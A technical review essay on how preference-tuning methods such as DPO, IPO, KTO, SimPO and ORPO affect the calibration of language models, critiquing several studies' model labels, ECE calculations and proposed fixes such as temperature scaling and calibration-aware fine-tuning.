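According to LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card*, Vicuna is Llama 2 fine-tuned with SFT on about 125,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site where people post their chats with ChatGPT. Vicuna therefore learned to imitate a model trained with RLHF, but no reward model scored Vicuna's own responses.

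The Tulu label is also doubtful. Xiao and colleagues call the model a DPO version but link to the final release, *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B*. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) made that release by training the DPO version further with PPO, using rewards for answers that software can check. If Xiao and colleagues tested the linked model, the only PPO-trained model in their comparison is labelled DPO.

The other two labels are correct. Ai2's *OLMo-2-1124-7B-DPO* (2024) is the version from before the reinforcement learning stage of OLMo 2 training. The Mistral model is *Mistral-7B-Base-SFT-DPO*, which Princeton NLP released with the SimPO preprint.

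Even with correct labels, the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of the training method. Vicuna has an older base model and is about 19 percentage points less accurate than the others. Adding ECE to accuracy gives an estimated average confidence of 58% for Vicuna and 78% to 83% for the others. A weaker base model could explain both Vicuna's lower accuracy and confidence.

The ranking also depends on how the researchers calculate ECE. With 14 bins instead of ten, Olmo's ECE is 0.137 and Vicuna's is 0.142, a difference well within sampling error. Xiao and colleagues also report class-wise ECE, which they calculate separately for each letter and then average. With ten bins, Vicuna has the worst class-wise ECE of the four models, at 0.098.

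Xiao and colleagues chose these four models partly because they were poorly calibrated. They left out Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B after finding its calibration decent. The four models therefore can't show how overconfident DPO models usually are.

### Released models compared with their own base versions

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five chat models with their own pretrained versions, so that differences between base models would not affect each comparison. The models answered 22,267 factual questions in their own words, and confidence was the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The table counts a wrong answer as a confident error if the model's confidence in it was at least 95%.

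| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 0.097 → 0.378 | 97 → 1,366 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 0.042 → 0.400 | 50 → 1,768 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 0.018 → 0.262 | 38 → 596 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 0.017 → 0.264 | 56 → 560 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 0.066 → 0.371 | 104 → 2,061 |

ECE rose by 0.29 on average, while accuracy fell by about 9 points. If the models were overconfident at every confidence level, the drop in accuracy accounts for roughly a third of the rise in ECE.

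Some of the remaining rise probably comes from the prompt. In a separate test, the pretrained Mistral-7B made 63 confident errors. The chat version made 1,630 with its chat format, but only 864 with the same plain prompt as the pretrained model. With the plain prompt, only 51% of the increase remains for Mistral, 34% for Qwen3-8B and 15% for Llama-3-8B, so Huang and colleagues' own counts don't support their conclusion that the changed weights cause most of the increase.

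Comparing these pairs also mixes the effects of every training stage. Huang and colleagues therefore followed the Tulu 3 models through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and found that confident errors increased in each of the last two stages. This shows that either stage can add overconfidence, but because reinforcement learning started from the DPO model, it doesn't show which would add more from the same starting point.

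### Does preference collapse spread to multiple-choice answers?

Xiao and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to preference collapse, the tendency to exaggerate people's preferences. They argue that this tendency generalises to pairs the model has never seen, including the options on a multiple-choice test, so the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that answer is correct.

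Xiao and colleagues' evidence is mainly the overconfidence they want to explain. In their conference slides, they support the claim with the calibration results for all four models. But Vicuna shows the same pattern without any preference training of its own, so something else must be able to cause it. They also plot Tulu's ECE after pretraining, SFT and DPO, which helps show when calibration changed but not why. The squeezing effect could produce the same overconfidence.

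In theory, preference collapse need not spread this way, since answer letters that earn equal rewards keep their relative probabilities at the optimum. A better test would be to train many models with DPO and measure how strongly each exaggerates people's preferences between unseen chat responses. If Xiao and colleagues are right, the models that exaggerate most should also be the most overconfident on multiple-choice questions, after controlling for accuracy.

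### One temperature for every question

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes it as a simple correction for classifiers. A T above 1 spreads the probability more evenly across the options. Developers choose T using questions with known answers, without changing the model's weights. Accuracy doesn't change because the most likely option stays the same.

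A single temperature T can completely undo sharpening that raises the odds to the same power on every question. Suppose a calibrated model gives its first choice 70% on a two-option question, and training cubes the odds, which raises its confidence to 93%. Setting T = 3 takes the cube root of the odds and restores 70%.

The table shows ECE before and after correction by temperature scaling and by calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), the method Xiao and colleagues propose. They fitted both methods on the same three sources as the main test and also tested the corrected models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

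| Model | Original | Temperature | CFT | ARC: original | ARC: temperature | ARC: CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Olmo | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |
| Vicuna | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |

On the main test, temperature scaling removed 57% to 60% of the ECE for Olmo, Mistral and Vicuna, but only 42% for Tulu. The remaining ECE is well above the 0.02 or so that a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance on 2,000 questions, so sharpening the answer probabilities by the same power on every question cannot fully explain these models' miscalibration.

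Preference training could leave such an error without changing which answers get the highest confidence. Suppose a calibrated model gives its first choice 60% on half of a set of two-option questions and 90% on the other half. On every question, annotators prefer that choice 60% of the time, whether or not it is right, so the preference odds are 1.5. At β = 0.2, the optimal policy multiplies the model's odds by 1.5 to the power 1/β, which is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. Confidence rises from 60% to 92% and from 90% to 99%, but accuracy doesn't change, so ECE rises from 0 to 0.20.

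Correcting the first group would take a temperature of 6, and correcting the second would take 1.9. At T = 3, confidence is 69% in the first group, which is too high, and 80% in the second, which is too low. No single temperature brings ECE below about 0.09. These figures are close to Mistral's 0.201 and 0.080, but four models are far too few to confirm the explanation.

Training does more serious damage when it makes a model more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. With two options, temperature scaling can never change how answers rank by confidence. With three or more, *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) shows that it occasionally can. For example, suppose one question's options have probabilities of 58%, 21% and 21%, and another's have 51%, 46% and 3%. At T = 3, the top probabilities become 41% and 42%, so the second question now has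 the more confident answer. Such reversals require an unusual combination of probabilities among the losing options, so they offer little help in practice.

Measuring this kind of damage requires AUROC, which Xiao and colleagues don't report. Huang and colleagues measured confidence by how much a model's sampled answers differed in meaning, and found an AUROC of 0.78 for the pretrained models but 0.51 for the chat models, barely better than chance. When they sampled ten more answers to each question that had produced a confident error, the chat models kept repeating the same wrong answer in 68.4% of cases.

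One way to handle uneven sharpening is to use more than one temperature. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* predicts a separate temperature for each token, which could also change how answers rank by confidence. In *Thermometer*, Shen, Das and colleagues (2024) aim for calibration that works across tasks.

A single temperature can also fail on a new kind of question. On ARC-Challenge, it removed only 12% of Olmo's ECE. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat this as the method's main weakness. Their alternative, CALM, fine-tunes the model on correct answers and adjusts the loss so that its predictions on other questions don't become too concentrated. They use the same four models and again describe Vicuna as trained with RLHF.

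However, the evidence from Olmo is unreliable. When Xiao and colleagues recalculated Olmo's ARC-Challenge scores with 14 bins, ECE after temperature scaling fell from 0.116 to 0.027, and ECE after CFT rose from 0.023 to 0.057. The recalculation reversed the ranking of the two methods, and differences this large suggest that something besides the bins may have changed.

### Fine-tuning on the right answers

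CFT trains the released model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, with five passes through the data. The loss is the negative log of the probability the model gives to the correct letter, so the method is in effect ordinary SFT. Xiao and colleagues also tried adding a term that directly penalises miscalibration, but it made little difference, so they report results without it.

They suggest that CFT works by teaching the model about the subject, which mostly lowers its confidence in wrong answers. But accuracy on the main test rose by only 1 to 4 points, much less than ECE fell, so most of the improvement in calibration came from lower confidence. A simpler explanation is that the SFT loss itself favours calibrated probabilities, as in Xie and colleagues' recalibration after reinforcement learning.

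Label smoothing also trains on the right answer, but moves a small part of the target probability to the other options. It left ECEs of 0.190 for Tulu, 0.187 for Mistral, 0.122 for Vicuna and 0.101 for Olmo. This difference is harder to explain, because with a small enough shift the two losses are nearly identical and should give similar results. The settings may have differed in some other way.

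CFT did not noticeably harm the models' general responses. When GPT-4 compared responses from the CFT and original models, it preferred the CFT response 46% to 62% of the time.

However, temperature scaling gave all four models a lower class-wise ECE than CFT on the main test, at 0.034 to 0.049 compared with 0.058 to 0.080. The calibration plots for individual answer letters show errors that partly cancel when combined across letters. A model can be too confident when it picks A and not confident enough when it picks C, and still look well calibrated overall.

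### Calibratable and non-calibratable models

Xiao and colleagues propose that a model's accuracy determines whether anyone can calibrate it without making it less accurate. They define a target accuracy, a*, as the highest accuracy any model of a given type can reach with an ECE of 0. A model with accuracy a below a* is in the calibratable regime, where an ECE of 0 is possible. A model above a* is in the non-calibratable regime, where it is not. In both regimes, they give the bound

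ECE ≤ 2 × |a* − a|

This is a bound on class-wise ECE, and it doesn't hold for every model. The proof shows only that, for each level of accuracy, some model satisfies it. Suppose a* is 60%, and a model is right 55% of the time but always gives the letter it chooses 100% probability. If its choices and errors are spread evenly over the four letters, its class-wise ECE is 0.225, more than twice the bound of 0.10. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that models can lie above the bound and describe such models as poorly trained.

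The non-calibratable regime follows from the definition of a*, and nobody knows where the threshold lies for a real model. A highly accurate model can still have an ordinary ECE of 0 if it gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy.

To study the second regime, they trained the models on the text of the questions as well as the correct answer letters. Accuracy on the main test rose to 83–91%, and ECE was 0.09 to 0.12. Adding a calibration penalty, a method called regularized CFT, left ECE almost unchanged for Tulu, Olmo and Mistral and reduced their accuracy by 3 to 8 points. Vicuna's ECE fell from 0.122 to 0.047, but its accuracy dropped from 83% to 60%.

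Before the penalty, accuracy rose by 26 to 40 points, a surprisingly large gain from only 3,000 questions. Regularized CFT kept most of this gain for three models, but on ARC-Challenge it was no more accurate than ordinary CFT, except by 0.1 points for Olmo. Overlap between the training and test questions could explain this pattern. If there was overlap, the results provide little evidence about a trade-off between accuracy and calibration on new questions.

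### Correcting confident errors in open-ended answers

Corrections have been less successful when models answer in their own words. Huang and colleagues tried five methods that leave the model's weights unchanged, including asking the model to correct itself and comparing repeated samples. None removed more than 8.3% of confident errors while keeping at least 97% of the right answers. Repeated self-correction also turned some right answers into wrong ones.

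Changing DPO itself worked better. The modified version sets a limit, based on the model's uncertainty, on how far training can widen the margin between the chosen and rejected responses. After several passes of training, Mistral-7B made up to 35.3% fewer confident errors with this version than with ordinary DPO, a reduction of 850 that left about 1,560.

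## Do IPO, KTO and SimPO preserve calibration better than DPO?

A literature search found no ECE or AUROC results for models trained with IPO, KTO or SimPO, so it is not yet known whether these methods preserve calibration better than DPO. Their loss functions suggest that IPO is the most likely to, because it limits how far training separates two responses even when every label favours the same one. KTO and SimPO do not limit this separation. Controlled studies have compared the methods on accuracy, factuality and diversity. Any differences in accuracy would change ECE even if confidence stayed the same.

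### IPO limits the margin

Azar and colleagues, who introduced IPO in 2023, showed that DPO's ideal margin is infinite when one response always wins. DPO fits the log-odds of a preference, which are 0.4 for a 60% preference, 4.6 for 99% and infinite for 100%. IPO fits the preference probability itself, which can't exceed 1. Its loss is

loss = (M − 1/(2β))²

where M is again the margin that the chosen response has gained over the rejected one, relative to the reference model. If a share p of people prefer A to B, the average loss is lowest when A's margin over B is (2p − 1)/(2β). Under DPO, the best margin is log[p/(1 − p)]/β. The table compares the two at β = 0.1, for responses that are equally likely under the reference model.

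| People who prefer A | DPO margin | A's share after DPO | IPO margin | A's share after IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2.0 | 88% | 0.5 | 62% |
| 60% | 4.1 | 98% | 1 | 73% |
| 90% | 22 | over 99.99% | 4 | 98% |
| 100% | infinite | 100% | 5 | 99.3% |

Part of this contrast comes from using the same β in two different formulas. IPO with β = 0.025 gives a 60% preference a margin of 4, almost the same as DPO with β = 0.1. At that β, IPO's limit for unanimous preferences is 20, which multiplies the odds by nearly 500 million. Papers also write the IPO loss in different ways. Raheja and Pochhi use (βM − 1)², which doubles every IPO margin in the table.

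The last row of the table matters most in practice, because most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so every pair looks unanimous. A model that can't tell similar pairs apart has to average their conflicting labels, so the 60% row may describe it well. If a model trains long enough to memorise individual pairs, its behaviour gets closer to what the last row describes. IPO's advantage should therefore grow with the number of passes through the data.

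At β = 0.1, DPO's gradient is still three quarters of its initial strength when the margin reaches 5, whereas IPO's has fallen to zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that IPO handles noisy labels better because a mislabelled pair has bounded influence. The margin such a pair can produce is bounded, but its gradient is not. If response A already has a margin of 5 over response B and a new label favours B, IPO's gradient is twice as large as it was at the start of training, while DPO's is only about 25% larger. This strong gradient from minority labels keeps IPO's margins small when people disagree.

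Suppose a calibrated model assigns 70% probability to its preferred answer on two-option questions, and annotators choose that answer 60% of the time whether or not it is right. At β = 0.1, IPO raises the model's confidence to 86% and its ECE to 0.16, compared with an ECE of 0.29 under DPO. If every label favours the model's preferred answer, DPO moves toward 100% confidence at any β. IPO stops at 99.7% when β = 0.1, which is hardly better, but at 79% when β = 1. With such one-sided labels, β controls the final confidence under IPO but affects only how quickly the model approaches certainty under DPO.

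Like DPO, IPO constrains only the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, so the chosen response can still become less likely during training, as it did in Tang and colleagues' offline runs with the IPO loss.

### KTO follows the majority

KTO trains on single responses that carry a "desirable" or "undesirable" label. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, give the loss in terms of a score s:

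s = β × ( log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − z₀ )

loss for a desirable response = λ_D × (1 − σ(s))

loss for an undesirable response = λ_U × (1 − σ(−s))

The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much each kind of label counts. The reference point z₀ is the average KL divergence between the current model and the reference model, so a response scores above zero only if its log-ratio exceeds z₀. According to *SLIME* (2026), developers estimate z₀ from mismatched outputs within a training batch. These aren't fresh samples from the current model, so the estimate could be too low.

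If 60% of the labels for a response are "desirable" and the weights are equal, the average loss is

0.6 × (1 − σ(s)) + 0.4 × σ(s) = 0.6 − 0.2 × σ(s)

With z₀ fixed, this loss keeps falling as s rises, so there is no finite optimum. A 60% majority pushes s in the same direction as a unanimous one, only more weakly. DPO has a finite optimal margin for split preferences, so in theory KTO is less calibrated than DPO. Like the right-or-wrong reward in Xie and colleagues' experiment, KTO switches from one extreme to the other at a threshold. The threshold is 50% when λ_U and λ_D are equal and 67% when λ_U is twice λ_D. This fits the purpose of *KTO* (2024), which is to maximise the usefulness of responses rather than to predict preferences.

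KTO's loss flattens for extreme scores, which weakens the push on a response's probability. At β = 0.1, however, a response's log-ratio has to exceed z₀ by about 22 before the push falls to roughly a third of its maximum. A long response may have room for that, but the log-ratio of a one-word answer that starts at 50% can rise by at most 0.69, so the push barely weakens before the answer's probability reaches 100%.

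KTO's advantage over DPO is that it scores each response separately. Suppose training changes the log-ratios of a good and a bad response to −10 and −30. The margin is 20, as it would be at +10 and −10, so the DPO loss is the same in both cases. With β = 0.1, z₀ = 0 and weights of 1, the combined KTO loss is 0.78 in the first case and 0.54 in the second, compared with 1 before training. KTO therefore favours the outcome in which the good response gains probability, but it doesn't rule out the other, because the loss falls there too.

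### SimPO removes the reference model

*SimPO* (2024) replaces DPO's log-ratios with the average log-probability per token:

loss = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response, and γ is a target margin. The loss keeps falling after the margin passes γ, and if every label favours the same response, the optimal margin is infinite, as in DPO. With split labels, γ increases the optimal margin.

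Dividing by length also changes the effect of β, so for two 200-token responses, a SimPO β of 2 is equivalent to a β of 0.01 applied to the log-probability of the whole response. A 60% preference then leads to a log-probability gap between the responses of about 41 without γ, ten times DPO's margin at β = 0.1, and 53 with γ = 0.5. SimPO should therefore sharpen long responses much more than DPO does at these settings.

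For one-token answers, the same β would have the opposite effect. Without γ, a 60% preference would give the preferred letter a share of only 55%, however confident the starting model was. The loss doesn't include a reference model, so nothing in it preserves the model's original calibration. Developers can still limit the damage with a low learning rate or a short run. The collapse in the *ECHO* experiments happened with a similar loss.

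Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) also works without a reference model, but it includes an SFT term. With p(y) as the probability of a response and odds(y) = p(y)/(1 − p(y)), Karouzos and colleagues write the loss as

loss = −log p(y_w) − λ log σ( log[odds(y_w)/odds(y_l)] )

ORPO's SFT term directly rewards the model for making the chosen response likely, and it also discourages overconfidence when labels conflict. If a question has two one-token answers and 60% of labels favor one of them, the SFT term is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 60%, and the odds-ratio term is lowest at 55%. The optimum of the combined loss lies between the two, so ORPO wouldn't exaggerate the preference. If all the labels agree, both terms push the probability toward 100%.

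The table summarises the predictions, assuming that KTO's z₀ is fixed and its two weights are equal.

| Method | Finite margin at 60/40 | Finite margin if labels are unanimous | Uses a reference model | Directly supports good responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| IPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| KTO | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| SimPO | Yes | No | No | No |
| ORPO | Yes | No | No | Yes |

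No method has all four properties, and the table leaves out the accuracy of the labels.

### The nearest calibration measurement

*Beyond Reverse KL* reports ECE for variants of DPO that keep its logistic loss but replace the KL divergence in the underlying objective. The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's public preference data with β set to 0.1, 0.3 or 0.9. For each pair, they converted the model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses into a two-way probability. ECE increased during training, but it increased less when β was larger.

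This result supports the idea that stronger regularisation reduces overconfidence. But it concerns the model's confidence about which response an annotator chose, so it doesn't show whether the model became overconfident that its answers were true.

In the same experiments, the entropy of the models' output was 12.25 with ordinary DPO and 13.01 with the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref‖π). In theory, the forward divergence should make a model less extreme. At β = 0.1, it turns a 60% preference between two equally likely responses into 89%, compared with 98% under ordinary DPO. However, accuracy at picking the preferred response also dropped from 67.2% to 54.3%, close to chance, so some of the extra entropy may come from the model learning less from the preferences.

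### How accuracy differences would affect ECE

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared the methods using the same training code, data and starting models. The starting models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5, and the preference pairs came from these models' own attempts at GSM8K's training problems. Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 variants, using five random seeds for each.

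None of the variants was significantly more accurate than DPO after a correction for the number of comparisons. SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2% against DPO's 49.8%. ORPO had the highest average, 53.9%, but its lead over DPO was not significant after the correction.

At 7 billion parameters, SimPO had the highest accuracy. The table shows what each model's ECE would be if it always stated 95% confidence, so any differences in ECE would come only from accuracy.

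| Method | Accuracy, 1.5B | ECE at 95% confidence | Accuracy, 7B | ECE at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49.8% | 0.45 | 83.9% | 0.11 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.43 | 81.4% | 0.14 |
| KTO | 50.5% | 0.45 | 80.2% | 0.15 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 0.57 | 85.8% | 0.09 |

SimPO would look like the worst-calibrated method at the smaller size and the best at the larger one, purely because of its accuracy.

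SimPO's poor result at 1.5B may also come from its settings. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, so the chosen response's average log-probability per token must exceed the rejected response's by 5 to reach the target margin. An average chosen token would have to be about 150 times as likely as an average rejected one. Li didn't tune the settings for each variant, so the result is weak evidence of how SimPO would perform with a well-chosen β.

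IPO may be slightly more accurate than DPO in this setting, despite the lack of a significant difference, and higher accuracy alone would lower its ECE. Li found that a software fault had given some runs the same data order whatever their seed, and repeated the main comparison at 1.5B with three separate seeds. IPO's accuracy averaged 52.2% and DPO's 49.1%, with standard deviations of only 0.2 and 0.6 points.

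The advantage doesn't hold for every model. IPO did worse than DPO at 7B, where Li trained small add-on matrices instead of the whole model. In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) trained Falcon2-11B to prefer correct reasoning steps and also found that DPO did better on GSM8K, scoring 58.9% against 56.4% for IPO, 55.4% for ORPO and 54.6% for KTO. With 1,319 test problems, each score has a sampling error of about 1.4 points, so the order of the last three is uncertain.

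Answer format also complicates the comparison. Before training, Li's 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% when answers had to follow the required format and 62.9% when other formats were accepted. A model that gives the right answer in the wrong format would look extremely overconfident under the strict rule. At 7B, SimPO's answers followed the format especially well, which accounts for part of its lead.

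IPO limits the change in margin within each training pair, but the model can still lose accuracy, and with it calibration, on other prompts. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that training on unrelated preference data with either DPO or IPO lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, GSM8K and MATH. Training with an added penalty for moving away from the reference model preserved accuracy.

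Li's other tests would suit a calibration study better. On the multiple-choice tests ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the average accuracies of the trained 1.5B models were within half a percentage point of each other, so any sizeable difference in ECE would have to come from confidence. Li released the evaluation outputs, and if these include the probabilities of the answer options, other researchers could calculate ECE and AUROC without training any models.

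### Factuality and diversity

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMA-7B with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO, each from the same SFT model and with the same mix of helpfulness and safety preferences. They used Llama-3.1-70B to judge whether each response was at least as factual as a reference answer. To measure diversity, they generated 16 responses per prompt and averaged three metrics of how much the responses differed.

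The table gives the results at a sampling temperature of 1. AlpacaFarm resembles the training data, AlpacaEval is less similar, and Sequential Instructions contains harder versions of familiar tasks. Diversity is the average over these three sets and a summarisation test.

| Method | Factuality, AlpacaFarm | Factuality, AlpacaEval | Factuality, Sequential Instructions | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
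| SFT | 74.0% | 60.5% | 75.8% | 0.47 |
| PPO | 77.6% | 58.9% | 75.4% | 0.48 |
| DPO | 76.5% | 66.2% | 85.0% | 0.47 |
| KTO | 79.7% | 66.9% | 85.8% | 0.47 |
| ORPO | 77.6% | 62.1% | 81.1% | 0.48 |

KTO and DPO produced almost equally factual and diverse outputs, so these results give no sign that KTO distorts a model's output more than DPO, even though its lack of a finite optimum suggests it might. However, the two methods used different settings, with β at 0.5 for KTO and 0.1 for DPO. Every method except ORPO reduced diversity relative to SFT on one of the three diversity measures, which is based on how similar sentences are in meaning. That fits the prediction that ORPO's SFT term limits sharpening, but the diversity of answers to open-ended requests is weak evidence about a model's confidence in facts.

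PPO's apparent disadvantage in factuality is doubtful. At a temperature of 0.1, the paper gives two conflicting sets of PPO scores, 58.9% or 65.7% on AlpacaEval and 74.5% or 84.2% on Sequential Instructions. The higher scores would put PPO level with KTO.

Janiak and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 didn't reduce factuality, and suggested overconfidence as the likely reason. But diversity on AlpacaFarm roughly tripled for every method, including SFT, so the models weren't putting nearly all their probability on one response. They could still have been confident about the facts while varying their wording, and only a direct measurement of calibration would show whether that confidence was justified.

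The choice of training data may matter more than the choice among these losses. Karouzos and colleagues compared DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO on summarisation, question answering and safety. In one method for adapting a model to a new subject, they had a larger model respond to each prompt and labelled its response as better than the one already in the dataset. This improved performance on the new subject but caused mode collapse, in which a model's responses become very similar. The one-sided labels could explain the collapse, because DPO and KTO have no finite optimal margin when the labels always favour the same response. The larger model's uniform style could also explain it. Testing IPO would have helped to separate these explanations, but the study didn't include it.

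### Methods with "calibrated" in their names

In some related methods, "calibration" means something other than a match between confidence and accuracy. *Cal-DPO* (2024) calibrates the size of DPO's implicit rewards by adding a term to the loss that moves log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] toward the true reward divided by β. If the true rewards of two responses are 0.5 and −0.5 and β is 0.1, the targets are 5 and −5. The added term directly raises the probability of the good response, which DPO doesn't do. But a one-word answer that starts at 50% probability can't reach a log-ratio of 5, so training pushes its probability toward 100%, where its reward is closest to the target, even if the answer is right only 70% of the time.

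SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback) calibrates the ranking of responses, so that better ones have higher probability. Raheja and Pochhi describe its loss as max(0, 1 − βM), which falls to zero once the margin M reaches 1/β. Like IPO, it limits the margin, but the optimal margin doesn't depend on the size of the majority. At β = 0.1, a 51% preference and a unanimous one both lead to a margin of 10, or odds of about 22,000 to 1 between responses that were equally likely before training. The model would rank the responses correctly but be far too confident in many of them.

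Leng and colleagues use CDPO to mean calibrated DPO, which trains stated confidence. In Li's comparison, it means conservative DPO, which assumes each label has a small chance of being wrong. This assumption makes the ideal margin finite even when all the labels agree. With a 10% chance of error and β = 0.1, that margin is 22, more than four times IPO's limit at the same β.
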